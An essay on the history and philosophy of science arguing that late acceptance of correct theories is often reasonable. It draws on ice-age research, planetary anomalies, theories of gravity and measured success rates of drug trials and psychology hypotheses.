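# Why most scientific theories are discarded and why correct ones are often accepted late

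## The argument and the terms it uses

Theory acceptance is the process by which a scientific community comes to treat a theory as the best available account of its subject. Scientists propose many more theories than their communities accept, and some theories now taught as basic facts had little support for decades. People often blame these delays on established scientists stubbornly protecting what they already know. Another explanation is that a careful person would hold back if most promising theories fail and nobody can yet identify the rare good one.

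Research on the ice ages produced, in the same years, one theory that was eventually accepted and another that was discarded. In the 1920s and 1930s the Serbian engineer Milutin Milankovitch calculated how slow changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt alter the sunlight that reaches each latitude. He proposed that when northern summers were too weak to melt the winter's snow, the snow built up year after year, reflected more sunlight away and grew into an ice sheet. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) in *Past Climate Cycles* (2026), some textbook authors in the 1940s taught the theory as a plausible answer, but most geologists dismissed it for several reasons. Its dates did not fit the sequence of four ice ages worked out from gravel deposits and other surface features. Ice had spread in both hemispheres at once, although under the theory one hemisphere got more sunlight while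 the other got less. The changes in sunlight also looked far too small. One authority wrote in 1957 that the orbital chronology "must be stamped as illusory".

A year earlier Maurice Ewing and William Donn, of the Lamont Geological Observatory in New York, had published a theory of ice ages that did not depend on changes in the Earth's orbit. In their theory, the cycle starts with an ice-free Arctic Ocean, whose open water feeds heavy snowfall on the surrounding land, where ice sheets grow. The sheets hold so much water that the sea level drops, which blocks the shallow channels that carry warm currents into the Arctic. The ocean freezes over, the snowfall dwindles, the ice sheets shrink, the sea rises, and the warm currents return to start the cycle again. AIP's *Simple Models of Climate Change* (2025) calls this the most influential new theory of the period, and for a while many scientists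 found it at least partly plausible.

In 1957 an impartial geologist would have struggled to choose between Ewing and Donn's theory and Milankovitch's. Ewing and Donn had a mechanism strong enough to cause an ice age. Milankovitch's theory seemed to lack one, and although anyone could compute its dates, they contradicted the known record. Then critics pointed out that the Arctic channels are deep enough for water to pass even during an ice age, and later studies found no sign that the Arctic Ocean had been ice-free in the past hundred thousand years. A colleague eventually wrote to Ewing that it was "a beautiful idea which just didn't stand the test of time". Meanwhile oceanographers learned to extract long, undisturbed clay cores from the seabed. In 1976 James Hays, John Imbrie and Nicholas Shackleton found cycles of roughly 20,000, 40,000 and 100,000 years in such cores, in agreement with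 the orbital calculations. By the late 1970s most scientists accepted that the orbit sets the timing of the ice ages.

The old objection that the orbital effect was too small had still been a good one. A plausible reply came only in the 1980s, when Antarctic ice showed that carbon dioxide and methane had risen and fallen with temperature and so could have amplified the effect. Changes in these gases warm or cool the whole planet, which also explains why both hemispheres froze at once.

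### The argument in four steps

Call a theory promising if informed people at the time had good reason to work on it, whether or not it later proved right. The argument then runs:

1. For each theory that succeeds, many promising theories fail.
2. Before decisive tests, the eventual winner is hard to tell from the losers.
3. Adopting a wrong theory early is costly.
4. So delay in accepting a correct theory is often reasonable, and nobody has to assume stubbornness to explain it.

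Climate science in the 1960s illustrates the numbers behind premise 1. One expert counted 54 distinct hypotheses about the causes of climate change in 1960, and a colleague found 60 in 1968. These totals somewhat overstate the case, because several causes can operate together, as orbital changes and greenhouse gases did. Many of the hypotheses also had no supporter except their author, so they barely qualify as promising.

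The standard illustration of premise 2 is a pair of planets. Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, used it in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted, so astronomers inferred an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury was straying too, its elliptical orbit rotating 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers inferred another unseen planet and named it Vulcan, but never found it, because the error was in Newton's theory. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915. Nielsen claims that nobody could have known beforehand that the same reasoning would succeed for Uranus and fail for Mercury. Even after the search failed, Patel observes in a later write-up, a loyal Newtonian could always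 suppose that Vulcan was too small to see or hidden by dust, and could build a better telescope to check.

A second pair comes from Patel's *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview with the mathematician. Johannes Kepler's third law, which relates the time a planet takes to circle the Sun to its distance from the Sun, rested on about six data points, one for each known planet. Johann Bode later fitted a different curve to the same distances, a shifted geometric progression with a gap between Mars and Jupiter. Astronomers then discovered Uranus, which fitted Bode's curve, and Ceres, which filled the gap. But Neptune was far from where the curve predicted, and Bode's fit proved to be a numerical fluke. Anyone who backed theories for making successful predictions would have backed Bode's before Neptune was discovered.

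The four-ice-age sequence illustrates premise 3. Geologists built on it for generations and used it to rule out Milankovitch's theory, but it was wrong, as long cores revealed dozens of glaciations. Once accepted, a mistaken theory becomes a standard for judging other theories, which makes the mistake more harmful. The example also complicates the argument, because much of the delay here came from an error the community had already accepted. Theory risk is the chance that a promising theory is wrong, together with what people lose by relying on it if it is.

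Step 4 means that stubbornness isn't needed to explain late acceptance, though scientists may still have been stubborn. In the ice age case they probably were, since AIP describes geologists defending their chronology "passionately and skillfully" against the new evidence from the seabed. In other cases the evidence was missing. According to Physics World, physicists who resisted the idea that energy comes in discrete packets had no widely accepted evidence that this was a fundamental property before Einstein's 1907 work on the specific heat of solids.

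Some people conclude from premise 1 that, since so many theories have failed, the theories scientists accept today are doubtful too. Philosophers call the best-known version of this inference the pessimistic induction. The inference neither follows from the four steps nor supports them. Someone can believe both that scientists are right to be slow to accept theories and that the theories they finally accept are mostly sound.

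### Accepting, pursuing and using a theory

The argument is about the acceptance of theories, and it goes wrong if acceptance is confused with other attitudes. eCampusOntario's *Scientific Method*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it and using it. A community accepts a theory when it takes the theory to be the best available description of its subject. Scientists pursue a theory when they think it is worth developing further, which they can do without believing it. People use a theory when it is an adequate tool for a practical task.

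Engineers use classical physics to design bridges, although physicists no longer accept it as the best description of motion and gravity. Physicists pursue superstring theories, which treat particles and forces as vibrations of tiny strings, knowing that nobody has yet established them. Scientists in a field can use or pursue incompatible theories at the same time, but as a community they can accept only one of them as their description of a given subject.

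One scientist can also move between these attitudes toward a single theory. In 1955 Cesare Emiliani, who pioneered the reading of past climate from shells in seabed clay, found a rough match between the shell record and Milankovitch's curve, provided that the ice lagged the sunlight by about five thousand years. Emiliani was then pursuing the theory, and wrote that "a causal connection is suggested but not proved." By 1966 Emiliani believed the theory and was using it, projecting the curve forward to forecast a new glaciation within a few thousand years. The wider community took about another decade to do the same. The geochemist Wallace Broecker, who dated fossil coral reefs to find out when the seas had been high, took a position between pursuit and belief. In 1968 Broecker and collaborators called the orbital hypothesis "the number-one contender", which is strong support but stops short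 of calling it established.

Premise 3 applies mainly to accepting and using a theory. If the theory is wrong, scientists who merely pursued it have lost some time and money, while those who accepted it have built other work on it. The argument therefore does not excuse a field for neglecting a promising theory. Most geologists could reasonably decline to believe Milankovitch's theory in 1957, but if Emiliani, Broecker and a few others had declined to work on it, the evidence that settled the question would have come later or not at all. People who complain that scientists ignored a correct theory may mean that scientists did not believe it or that they did not work on it, and the four steps justify only the decision not to believe it.

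### Failed candidates and overturned theories

Counts of discarded theories often combine two kinds, failed candidates and overturned theories. A failed candidate is a theory that scientists pursued but never generally accepted. An overturned theory is one that they generally accepted and later replaced with another. Similarly, eCampusOntario reserves the word "rejected" for theories that a community once accepted. In this sense, phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things, was rejected, while M-theory, a version of string theory, is merely unaccepted. Among theories about the ice ages, Ewing and Donn's Arctic cycle is a failed candidate, and the four-ice-age sequence is an overturned theory.

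The number of failed candidates is evidence about how likely a new proposal is to be right, so it is relevant to premise 1. Pessimism about present science depends instead on how likely an accepted theory is to last, and the evidence for that is the number of overturned theories. Suppose that a field considers sixty hypotheses, accepts one, and keeps it for good. The fifty-nine failures are a good reason for caution about the sixty-first hypothesis, but they are no reason to doubt the accepted one, because the field never accepted the others.

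Which theories count as failed also depends on the date. Anyone listing them in 1957 would have included Milankovitch's. Every such list probably contains a few theories that will later be accepted, and nobody can say which ones.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about probability. To illustrate their terms, suppose you are searching a beach with a metal detector. Of the metal objects under the sand, 1 in 50 is a coin and the rest are junk. That share of coins, 2%, is the base rate. The prior probability is the chance you give a particular object of being a coin before you hear the detector's tone. If you know nothing special about the spot, the sensible prior is the base rate. Now suppose the detector gives a high tone for 80% of coins and 10% of junk. The likelihood ratio of a high tone is 80 divided by 10, or 8, so the tone is eight times as probable for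 a coin as for junk.

The rule for combining them, a form of Bayes' theorem, is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the tone are 1 to 49, so the odds after it are 8 to 49, a probability of about 14%. The tone was good evidence, but the object is still probably junk. A second positive result, from an independent and equally strong test, would raise the odds to 64 to 49, or about 57%.

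In these terms, premise 1 is that the base rate for promising theories is low. Premise 2 is that early evidence has a likelihood ratio not far from 1, because it would look much the same whether or not the theory were true. The early evidence for Milankovitch's theory was like this. By 1940 researchers were finding matches with the orbital curve everywhere, but dates for the ice ages could be off by thousands of years, and a curve with many wiggles will match something by chance. Asked for an opinion in 1952, a European scientist replied that with such an uncertain chronology any correspondence "appears fortuitous".

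Broecker's coral reefs on Barbados were better evidence. They dated to 125,000, 105,000 and 82,000 years ago, and the theory predicted high seas 127,000, 106,000 and 82,000 years ago. But the dates matched only for summer sunlight in one band of latitude, and being free to choose the band makes a false theory more likely to fit too. A chance match was less likely with the cores of 1976, because Hays, Imbrie and Shackleton could split the 20,000-year cycle into cycles of 19,000 and 23,000 years, the same pair that the newest astronomical calculations gave.

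Nielsen told Patel that apparent exceptions to established physics are everywhere and that 99.9% of the time the cause is mundane, which gives a rough base rate for a related group. In the 1990s, for instance, the Pioneer spacecraft were not quite where they should have been, and the accepted explanation is that they radiated slightly more heat in one direction than in the other. Taken literally, the figure means that evidence twenty times more probable under a new theory than under the old one would raise the new theory's probability to only about 2%. Reaching even odds would take a likelihood ratio of about a thousand. The figure is an impression rather than a count, and it covers every exception anyone reports. An exception that has survived decades of checking, as the one in Mercury's orbit had by 1915, belongs to a much smaller group with a higher base rate.

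### A popular version of the argument

Many people meet this reasoning in arguments about outsiders. Peter Donis's essay *Why Won't You Look at My New Theory?* (2016), written for the discussion site Physics Forums, addresses amateurs who cannot see why nobody will read their ideas. Donis says that when an observation seems to contradict established theory, either the theory is sound and someone has worked out its consequences wrongly, or something new is going on. Donis's example of the first is the Moon, which seemed to stray from its predicted path until astronomers correctly calculated the pull of the other planets. The example of the second is Mercury. According to Donis, almost all cases are like the Moon's, and non-scientists believe otherwise partly because popular histories leave out the dull cases and partly because they enjoy an underdog. They also like to think that anyone could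 be the next Einstein, forgetting that Einstein had mastered the physics he overthrew. Donis considers resistance rational and a necessary part of science, even when the resisted theory later wins. The physicist James Trefil made much the same argument in 2003 about continental drift, saying that geologists were right to doubt it until the data arrived in the 1960s.

The essay presents premise 1 well but the rest of the argument thinly. Donis asserts the frequencies without counting anything, and calls resistance rational without discussing the consequences of adopting a wrong theory. The base rate also depends on which theories are counted. Theories that amateurs post on a forum surely succeed less often than theories that informed people think worth pursuing, so we can infer little about Milankovitch, or about Ewing and Donn, from a low base rate among amateur theories.

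Donis rejects the rule that only people with credentials can produce a valid theory, saying it works "99.9999% of the time" but is still wrong. The history of ice age research supports this. Before Milankovitch, the main champion of the orbital theory was James Croll, a self-taught Scot who took jobs as a janitor and clerk to be near the books he needed. Ewing and Donn, who proposed the Arctic theory, were professional scientists at a leading observatory. Donis prefers to ask whether someone has learned what is already known. Croll, Ewing and Donn all had, so that question would not have identified the correct theory either.

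## Why discarded theories outnumber accepted ones

Donis asserted that nearly all new theories fail, but did not explain why. Carelessness explains some of the failures, but not those of Johannes Kepler or Urbain Le Verrier, the French astronomer whose calculations led to the discovery of Neptune. Both proposed theories that failed for reasons that would trip up anyone.

### One question draws many incompatible answers

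When ten theories contradict one another, at least nine are wrong. The number of wrong theories can grow for as long as scientists keep proposing new ones, but only one can be right. Most theories of gravity contradict one another, unlike many of the climate hypotheses of the 1960s.

General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. It already had a serious rival, a theory published in 1913 by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, in which gravity does not bend light. Observers at the solar eclipse of 1919 saw starlight bend around the Sun, which ruled out Nordström's theory. According to Pitts (2019), in *Progress and Gravity*, it was rational to prefer Einstein's theory before the eclipse only if one considered the evidence from Mercury's orbit, and perhaps not even then. General relativity still had rivals after the eclipse, because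 gravity bends light in other theories too, and physicists kept inventing them.

Debono and Smoot (2016), in *General Relativity and Cosmology*, list twenty theories of gravity besides Einstein's, starting with Newton's, and they include only those of historical significance. They mark four of the twenty as still viable, mostly within narrow limits. The failures include these:

| Theory | Year | Why it failed |
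|---|---|---|
| Nordström | 1913 | Predicts no bending of light |
| Whitehead | 1922 | Conflicts with everyday observation of the tides |
| Birkhoff | 1943 | Requires sound to travel as fast as light |
| Rosen | 1973 | Conflicts with the timing of a pulsar that orbits another star |
| TeVeS | 2004 | Unstable, and conflicts with a large galaxy survey |

Some philosophers of science long favoured Whitehead's theory of gravity. *Resource Letter PTG-1* (2010), a guide to the literature on gravity tests, reports that the evidence has conclusively ruled it out.

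In 2017 a single observation eliminated a family of competing theories that grew out of the discovery in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. *The Speed of Gravity and the Fate of Dark Energy* (Sakstein and Jain, 2025) describes two kinds of explanation for the speeding up. Either some unknown substance pushes space apart, the simplest candidate being a constant energy that fills all of space, or gravity departs from general relativity over very large distances. The second kind seemed hopeless at first, because laboratory and solar-system tests limit any extra force to about a thousandth of the strength of gravity. Then, in 2003, theorists discovered screening, in which the extra force fades wherever matter is dense. In a typical theory with screening, the Sun suppresses the force within about 300 light years, so no measurement inside the solar system could detect it.

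Such theories could speed up the cosmic expansion and still pass every existing test of gravity. One promising example, the covariant Galileon, adds a new field to Einstein's equations. Ezquiaga and Zumalacárregui (2017) report in *Dark Energy after GW170817* that it fitted the afterglow of the Big Bang, the large-scale spacing of galaxies and the locally measured expansion rate, which the standard model of cosmology has trouble matching.

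Most theories in the family also predicted that gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time, travel at a different speed from light. Detecting both from one distant event would test this, and *Testing General Relativity in Cosmology* (2018) notes that Lombriser and Taylor had worked out the consequences for these theories in 2016. On 17 August 2017 the LIGO and Virgo detectors picked up gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars (the collapsed cores of dead stars), and 1.74 seconds later the Fermi satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays, a form of light.

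The size of the limit follows from a short calculation. *The electromagnetic counterparts of compact binary mergers* (2019) puts the distance at about 130 million light years, so the signals travelled for about 4 × 10¹⁵ seconds. If they set out together, their speeds differed by

1.74 ÷ (4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁶

or less than one part in a thousand trillion. Nobody knows that they set out together, so Abbott and colleagues (2017), in *Gravitational Waves and Gamma-rays from a Binary Neutron Star Merger*, made cautious assumptions. They took a shorter distance, about 85 million light years, and allowed the gamma rays to leave up to ten seconds after the waves. The waves could then have been faster than light by at most 7 parts in 10¹⁶, or slower by at most 3 parts in 10¹⁵. More exotic accounts of the burst, with delays of up to a thousand seconds, widen the range only about a hundredfold.

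In the Galileon theory, two coefficients control the difference between the speeds of gravitational waves and light. Cosmological data had allowed them to be as large as about 0.1, but Ezquiaga and Zumalacárregui calculated that the neutron star merger limited them to less than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Physicists could set them to zero, but that leaves the simplest version of the theory, which already disagreed with the pattern of galaxies by seven standard deviations.

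Copeland, Kopp and colleagues (2018) tried to save some of the theories the merger had ruled out. In *Dark energy after GW170817, revisited*, they found a class in which gravitational waves and light travel at the same speed if matter is spread perfectly evenly, but the speeds differed again once the team accounted for the real universe's clumps and voids. Other theories never predicted a speed difference and survived, so the merger did not prove general relativity right.

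A test like this also covers theories that nobody has proposed yet, because a limit on some quantity applies to every theory that contains it, as Bamonti (2026) points out in *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* But there are always more possible theories. Since 2024 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies, has produced evidence that the push behind the universe's expansion changes over time. Bamonti shows that for a wide range of expansion histories, including those DESI's data favour, one can construct a modified theory of gravity that reproduces the history exactly, without any new substance. Measurements of the expansion alone, however precise, could therefore never distinguish such a theory from one with a new substance. In September, *Is DESI Seeing Dynamical Dark Energy, or a Cosmic Glitch in Gravity?* (2026) proposed another candidate,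 in which gravity is 0.8% weaker over cosmic distances. The next theories to be discarded may be ruled out by comparing how gravitational waves and light fade on their way to Earth. Modified theories generally predict a difference between the two, according to *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (2026).

### The reasoning that finds truths also yields errors

To predict a planet's path, an astronomer needs a law of gravity and an auxiliary assumption that the list of bodies pulling on the planet is complete. If the planet strays from the predicted path, either the law or the assumption could be wrong. When Uranus strayed, Le Verrier attributed the deviation to a missing body, which turned out to be Neptune.

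Le Verrier then studied fifty years of records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun. *Tests of General Relativity* (Asmodelle, 2017) recounts that in 1859 he found Mercury's orbit turning 39 arcseconds per century faster than the pull of the known planets could explain, and that Simon Newcomb revised the figure to 43 in 1882. Le Verrier again blamed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, but this time Newton's law of gravity was at fault. Einstein's theory accounted for 43 arcseconds, which was within the error of astronomers' estimate at the time, 45 plus or minus 5.

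Astronomers found Neptune by inferring that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus's orbit. This gave them good reason to look for another planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist. The same kind of reasoning can produce both discoveries and mistakes, and scientists who refuse to use it until it is infallible will miss the discoveries.

Later physicists made the opposite mistake and blamed the law when something else was at fault. In 1986 Ephraim Fischbach and colleagues reanalysed the physicist Loránd Eötvös's old comparisons of how gravity acts on different materials, and proposed a fifth force of nature, about a hundredth as strong as gravity and with a range of a few hundred metres. According to *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* (Will, 2014), two early experiments seemed to detect the force, but the others then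 found nothing, and within a few years physicists agreed there was no credible evidence for it.

The slight drift of the Pioneer spacecraft led to far more theories. Its size was temptingly close to a number that physicists can calculate from the expansion rate of the universe, and they wrote hundreds of papers about the drift after it was announced in 1998. Most proposed changes to gravity or other new physics. Jonathan Katz soon suggested the explanation that is now accepted, the push from the spacecraft's own waste heat, but the data to check this properly became available only years later. An anomaly usually has one main cause, but until the theories can be tested, any interested physicist can propose another.

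### Few data fit many patterns

Kepler's first theory of the planets was much more beautiful than the ones we remember. Astronomers of the 1590s knew six planets, which leave five gaps between their orbits, and there are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube. Kepler proposed that one solid fits in each gap, with its faces touching the inner planet's sphere and its corners touching the outer one's. The theory seemed to fit Copernicus's figures for the distances. To confirm it, Kepler needed the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, which were ten times more precise than any before them. Terence Tao told Patel that the theory was off by about 10% when compared with Brahe's data, and that no adjustment fixed it.

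Years of further work on Brahe's data produced the two laws about the shape of the orbits and the planets' changing speed. The third law came about ten years later, in a book about the musical harmonies of the planets, in which Kepler also assigned the Earth the notes mi, fa, mi. If T is the time a planet takes to go round the Sun in years, and a is its distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's distance, the law is

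T² = a³

Bode's rule concerns the distances alone:

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

Here n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. Mercury gets 0.4 by leaving out the second term, and n = 3 had no planet. Both formulas fitted the six known planets well. The bodies that astronomers discovered later tested them:

| Body | Distance by Bode's rule | Actual distance | Period by Kepler's law | Actual period |
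|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus (1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 | 84 years | 84 years |
| Ceres (1801) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
| Neptune (1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 | 165 years | 165 years |

Tao considers Kepler lucky that six points gave the right answer. That is a little unfair, because Kepler's formula was less flexible than Bode's rule. Kepler had two numbers to adjust, the power and a constant, which left four planets as a test. Bode's rule has three adjustable numbers, an exception for Mercury and an empty place, so it was almost certain to fit.

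But Kepler also spent some twenty years trying different relationships, and Tao suspects that many failed and never reached print. A good fit is weaker evidence when it follows many failed attempts. If someone tries a hundred formulas, each with an independent 1% chance of fitting by luck, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A reader who sees only the published formula can't know how many others were tried.

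New subjects nearly always have few data, and theorists propose explanations without waiting for more. Many of these explanations will fit the available data, most of them by accident.

### Scientists also replace theories they have accepted

Nordström's theory, Vulcan and the nested solids were failed candidates. Overturned theories add to the number of discarded ones, and the philosopher K. Brad Wray argues in *Discarded theories* (2016) that we should expect theories to be overturned even if scientists do nothing wrong.

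Wray starts from the fact that every theory represents only part of the world. A theory that included everything would be useless, so scientists choose what to include based on their research interests, by which Wray means the problems they want to solve, not their careers or politics. Early modern astronomers wanted to predict where the planets would appear, so their models ignored the planets' colour and, for a long time, their mass.

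As scientists solve the problems they started with, they turn to new ones, which eventually depend on something their theory left out. Mass, for example, began to matter when Newton wanted a single physics for the Earth and the heavens. The air pump let seventeenth-century investigators ask what happens to animals and candles without air, and Aristotle's physics was of little use to them. Scientists may then replace a theory even though it solved its original problems well. Wray concludes that a discarded theory is often a sign of a healthy science, and that many of today's theories will also be discarded.

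*Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science* objects to a related claim of Wray's, arguing that if scientists' interests and preferences selected the surviving theories, science would go through fads as art does. This objection weakens the argument about discarded theories less, because interests can decide which problems a theory has to solve while evidence decides whether it solves them.

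Wray's own examples fit less well with the claim that changes in scientists' interests cause theory change. Astronomers once thought that solid spheres carried the planets round. They started to ask what else could keep planets in their orbits after comets in the 1570s and 1580s appeared to pass straight through the spheres, so the new interest followed from evidence against the old belief. Mercury fits even less well, because astronomers had wanted exact orbits long before 1859, and Newton's theory failed by a standard they already held. Wray accepts that interests are only one cause of theory change. They seem to explain well why an accepted theory runs into difficulty, but less well why scientists discard it.

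Replacement contributes less to the imbalance than one might think. Suppose a field has accepted k theories of one subject in succession, and each of them beat m rivals. The field now accepts one theory and has discarded

(k − 1) + k × m

With three accepted theories and five failed rivals for each, that makes 17 discarded theories, of which only two are overturned ones.

### How to count theories

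A ratio such as 17 to 1 depends on what counts as one theory. The family that the 2017 merger eliminated contains several functions that a theorist can choose freely, so it can be counted as one failure or infinitely many. Brans-Dicke theory, a rival of general relativity from 1961, raises the same problem with a single adjustable number, ω. According to Will, a mass in this theory curves space (1 + ω) ÷ (2 + ω) times as much as it does in general relativity, so the two theories become indistinguishable as ω grows. Radio signals to the Cassini spacecraft showed that this ratio is at most about 0.000025 below 1, which requires ω to be more than about 40,000. One could count Brans-Dicke theory as a survivor, or count every version of it with a smaller ω as a failure.

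Coarse counting has the opposite effect. If the only theories counted are that gravity is a force and that gravity is curvature, there has been one failure and one success. The argument about caution should count proposals distinct enough that a scientist might spend years on one, because that is the level at which scientists choose what to work on. On that basis gravity still has far more failures than successes, though fewer failures than the published lists suggest. Will says that many of the alternatives from the 1970s and 1980s were "straw-man" theories, which their inventors devised to show that such theories could exist or to illustrate some property. Few people ever had good reason to pursue them, so they do not belong in the count.

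Theories also don't always fail as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* discusses whether scientists abandon theories entirely or keep some parts. The same question applies to Larry Laudan's list of successful theories that were later abandoned. Newton's theory of gravity counts as discarded, yet Debono and Smoot require every acceptable theory of gravity, including general relativity, to give Newton's results where gravity is weak. It is therefore inaccurate to count Newton's theory as simply a failure or simply a success.

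The historical record distorts the count further. It undercounts failures because failed ideas tend to disappear, like the relationships that Kepler probably tried and never published, and because lists of historically significant theories omit the insignificant ones. It also undercounts successes, because people stop thinking of an idea as a theory once nobody disputes it. Few would think to list the circulation of the blood, for example. I know of no way to tell which omission is larger, so the record supports "many failures for each success" much better than it supports any particular number.

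Hindsight also affects which theories people remember as promising. In *Throwing the book at bad ideas*, Ball (2015) describes a good theory as one that explains things adequately without too many arbitrary assumptions, agrees with observation and preferably makes predictions. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy more or less met that standard for centuries, while Planck's idea that energy comes in packets did not at first. People who judge past theories by how they turned out will count Planck's as promising but not Ptolemy's, and will therefore find that promising theories usually succeed.

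## Measured success rates of scientific ideas

Hindsight distorts success rates less if researchers first list the ideas that people called promising at the time and then find out what became of them. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did this for medicine in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003). They searched six major basic science journals from 1979 to 1983 and found 101 articles whose authors clearly stated that the work promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then checked how far each idea had progressed by October 2002.

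| Stage reached | Ideas, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licence for clinical use | 5 |
| Extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the new treatment and which get a comparison. The success rate ranges from 27% to 1%, depending on which row counts as success. The group probably includes some ideas that informed colleagues didn't think promising, because scientists writing for a leading journal have reason to exaggerate the promise of their own work. The count may also miss a few successes that came after the cut-off date, but probably not many, since ideas without a published human study after 10 to 12 years rarely got one later.

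Some ideas may have stalled because nobody paid to develop them. Findings with an author from industry moved into human testing about eight times as fast as the rest. Companies may have picked better ideas, or they may have had more money to run trials. If money was the reason, many of the 74 ideas that never reached a randomised trial are untested rather than wrong.

*Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, an article by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, describes an analysis of 1,026 agents that researchers had tried on animals with strokes. The agents that went on to human testing had shrunk the area of dead brain tissue in animals by about as much as the agents that didn't. Either the developers ignored the animal results when choosing which agents to test in people, or the results were little help in choosing. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, and only the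 second supports Premise 2, that early evidence barely distinguishes ideas that will succeed from ideas that will fail.

The definition of success matters just as much in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review of treatments for acute injuries. Of 1,257 studies in small rodents, 20% led to human trials of the same or a related use. The reviewers could trace the outcomes of 83 of the drug therapies that reached human trials. Only three, about 4%, were new drugs that regulators approved for the injury being studied. Another four succeeded with caveats, and 29, such as statins, were approved for some other condition. Counting all 36 as successes raises the rate to 43%.

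### Drugs in human trials

Medicine has better records of failure than most fields, because drug trials are expensive, public and subject to a regulator's decision. A new drug usually passes through three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with existing treatment or a placebo in many more patients. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, followed 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, each consisting of one drug for one disease. The share that passed each phase, and then the regulator's review, multiplies out to the overall rate:

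0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067

Of 1,000 programmes that enter Phase I, about 67 end in an approved treatment, and more than half of those that get past Phase I stop in Phase II. Earlier analyses in the same series put the approval rate from Phase I at 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. Roland (2026) reported in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that success rates across the industry had not changed from the year before.

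Other estimates are about twice as high. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) drew on 406,038 trial records. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of drugs that entered Phase I at large companies with the number that won a first approval. For a longer view, *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected 60 failure rates from 25 publications.

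| Count | What it followed | Period | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chancellor | 10,954 pairs of drug and disease | 2014–2023 | 6.7% |
| Wong and colleagues | 21,143 compounds | 2000–2015 | 13.8% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | New drugs from 18 large companies | 2006–2022 | 14.3% |
| Filipova and colleagues | Average of published rates | 2010–2017 | about 9% |

Much of the gap between Chancellor's and Schuhmacher's success rates comes from what they count as an attempt. If a company tries one drug against five cancers and regulators approve it for one of them, Chancellor counts one success in five attempts, while Schuhmacher counts one success in one attempt.

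According to Filipova and colleagues, the average failure rate was 90% in the 1960s, fell to 80% in the 1980s and was 91% in the 2010s. Several of these researchers work for organisations that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives to it, and they attribute much of the failure to poor animal tests. Their affiliations are a reason for caution about this explanation, but they took the rates from other people's publications. The samples overlap a good deal, so the 60 rates amount to fewer than 60 independent measurements.

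About 77% of the failures were biological, mostly because the drug didn't work or wasn't safe, and the rest were commercial, strategic or undisclosed. So of every 100 drugs that enter trials, about 9 win approval, 70 fail for biological reasons and 21 are dropped for other reasons. Leaving out those 21 raises the success rate only to about 11%. But a drug can fail for biological reasons even when the idea behind it is right, for example if it lowers blood pressure as predicted but damages the liver.

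The rate also depends on which drugs companies choose to develop. Programmes for blood diseases succeed 19.1% of the time in Chancellor's data, against 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. Chancellor suggests that a falling rate may partly be a good sign, since a company that only copied existing drugs would succeed more often. Companies have also started looking for signs of effectiveness in Phase I, so they drop weak drugs earlier. Roland reports that at small companies using AI, mostly to design molecules, 75% of programmes recently passed Phase I, well above the rate at similar companies without it. Their Phase II rate was no better, and too few programmes have finished Phase III to give an overall figure.

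### Tested hypotheses in psychology

Psychologists have no regulator to rule on their hypotheses, so researchers have to estimate how many are true. Most estimates start from a large replication project, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Ninety-seven percent of the original results were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce data so extreme. Only 36% of the repeats were significant.

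Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, estimated how likely 44 hypotheses from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology were to be true before anyone tested them. They gave psychologists $100 each to trade contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated and nothing if it didn't, so the price of a contract is a rough estimate of the chance of replication. Market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 29 of the 41 studies that were finished, and a survey of the same people did so for 23 of 40.

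To get from the price to the probability that a hypothesis is true, one has to allow for errors in the replication. Suppose a contract trades at 55 cents, the replication would detect a real effect 95% of the time, and a false hypothesis would pass by luck 2.5% of the time. If p is the probability that the hypothesis is true, then

0.55 = 0.95p + 0.025(1 − p)

so p is about 0.57. Dividing the odds by the likelihood ratio of the original experiment gives the probability before that experiment took place. The median across the 44 hypotheses was 8.8%, and individual values ran from 0.7% to 66%. After the original positive result the median rose to 56%. A successful replication then raised it to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to 6.3%.

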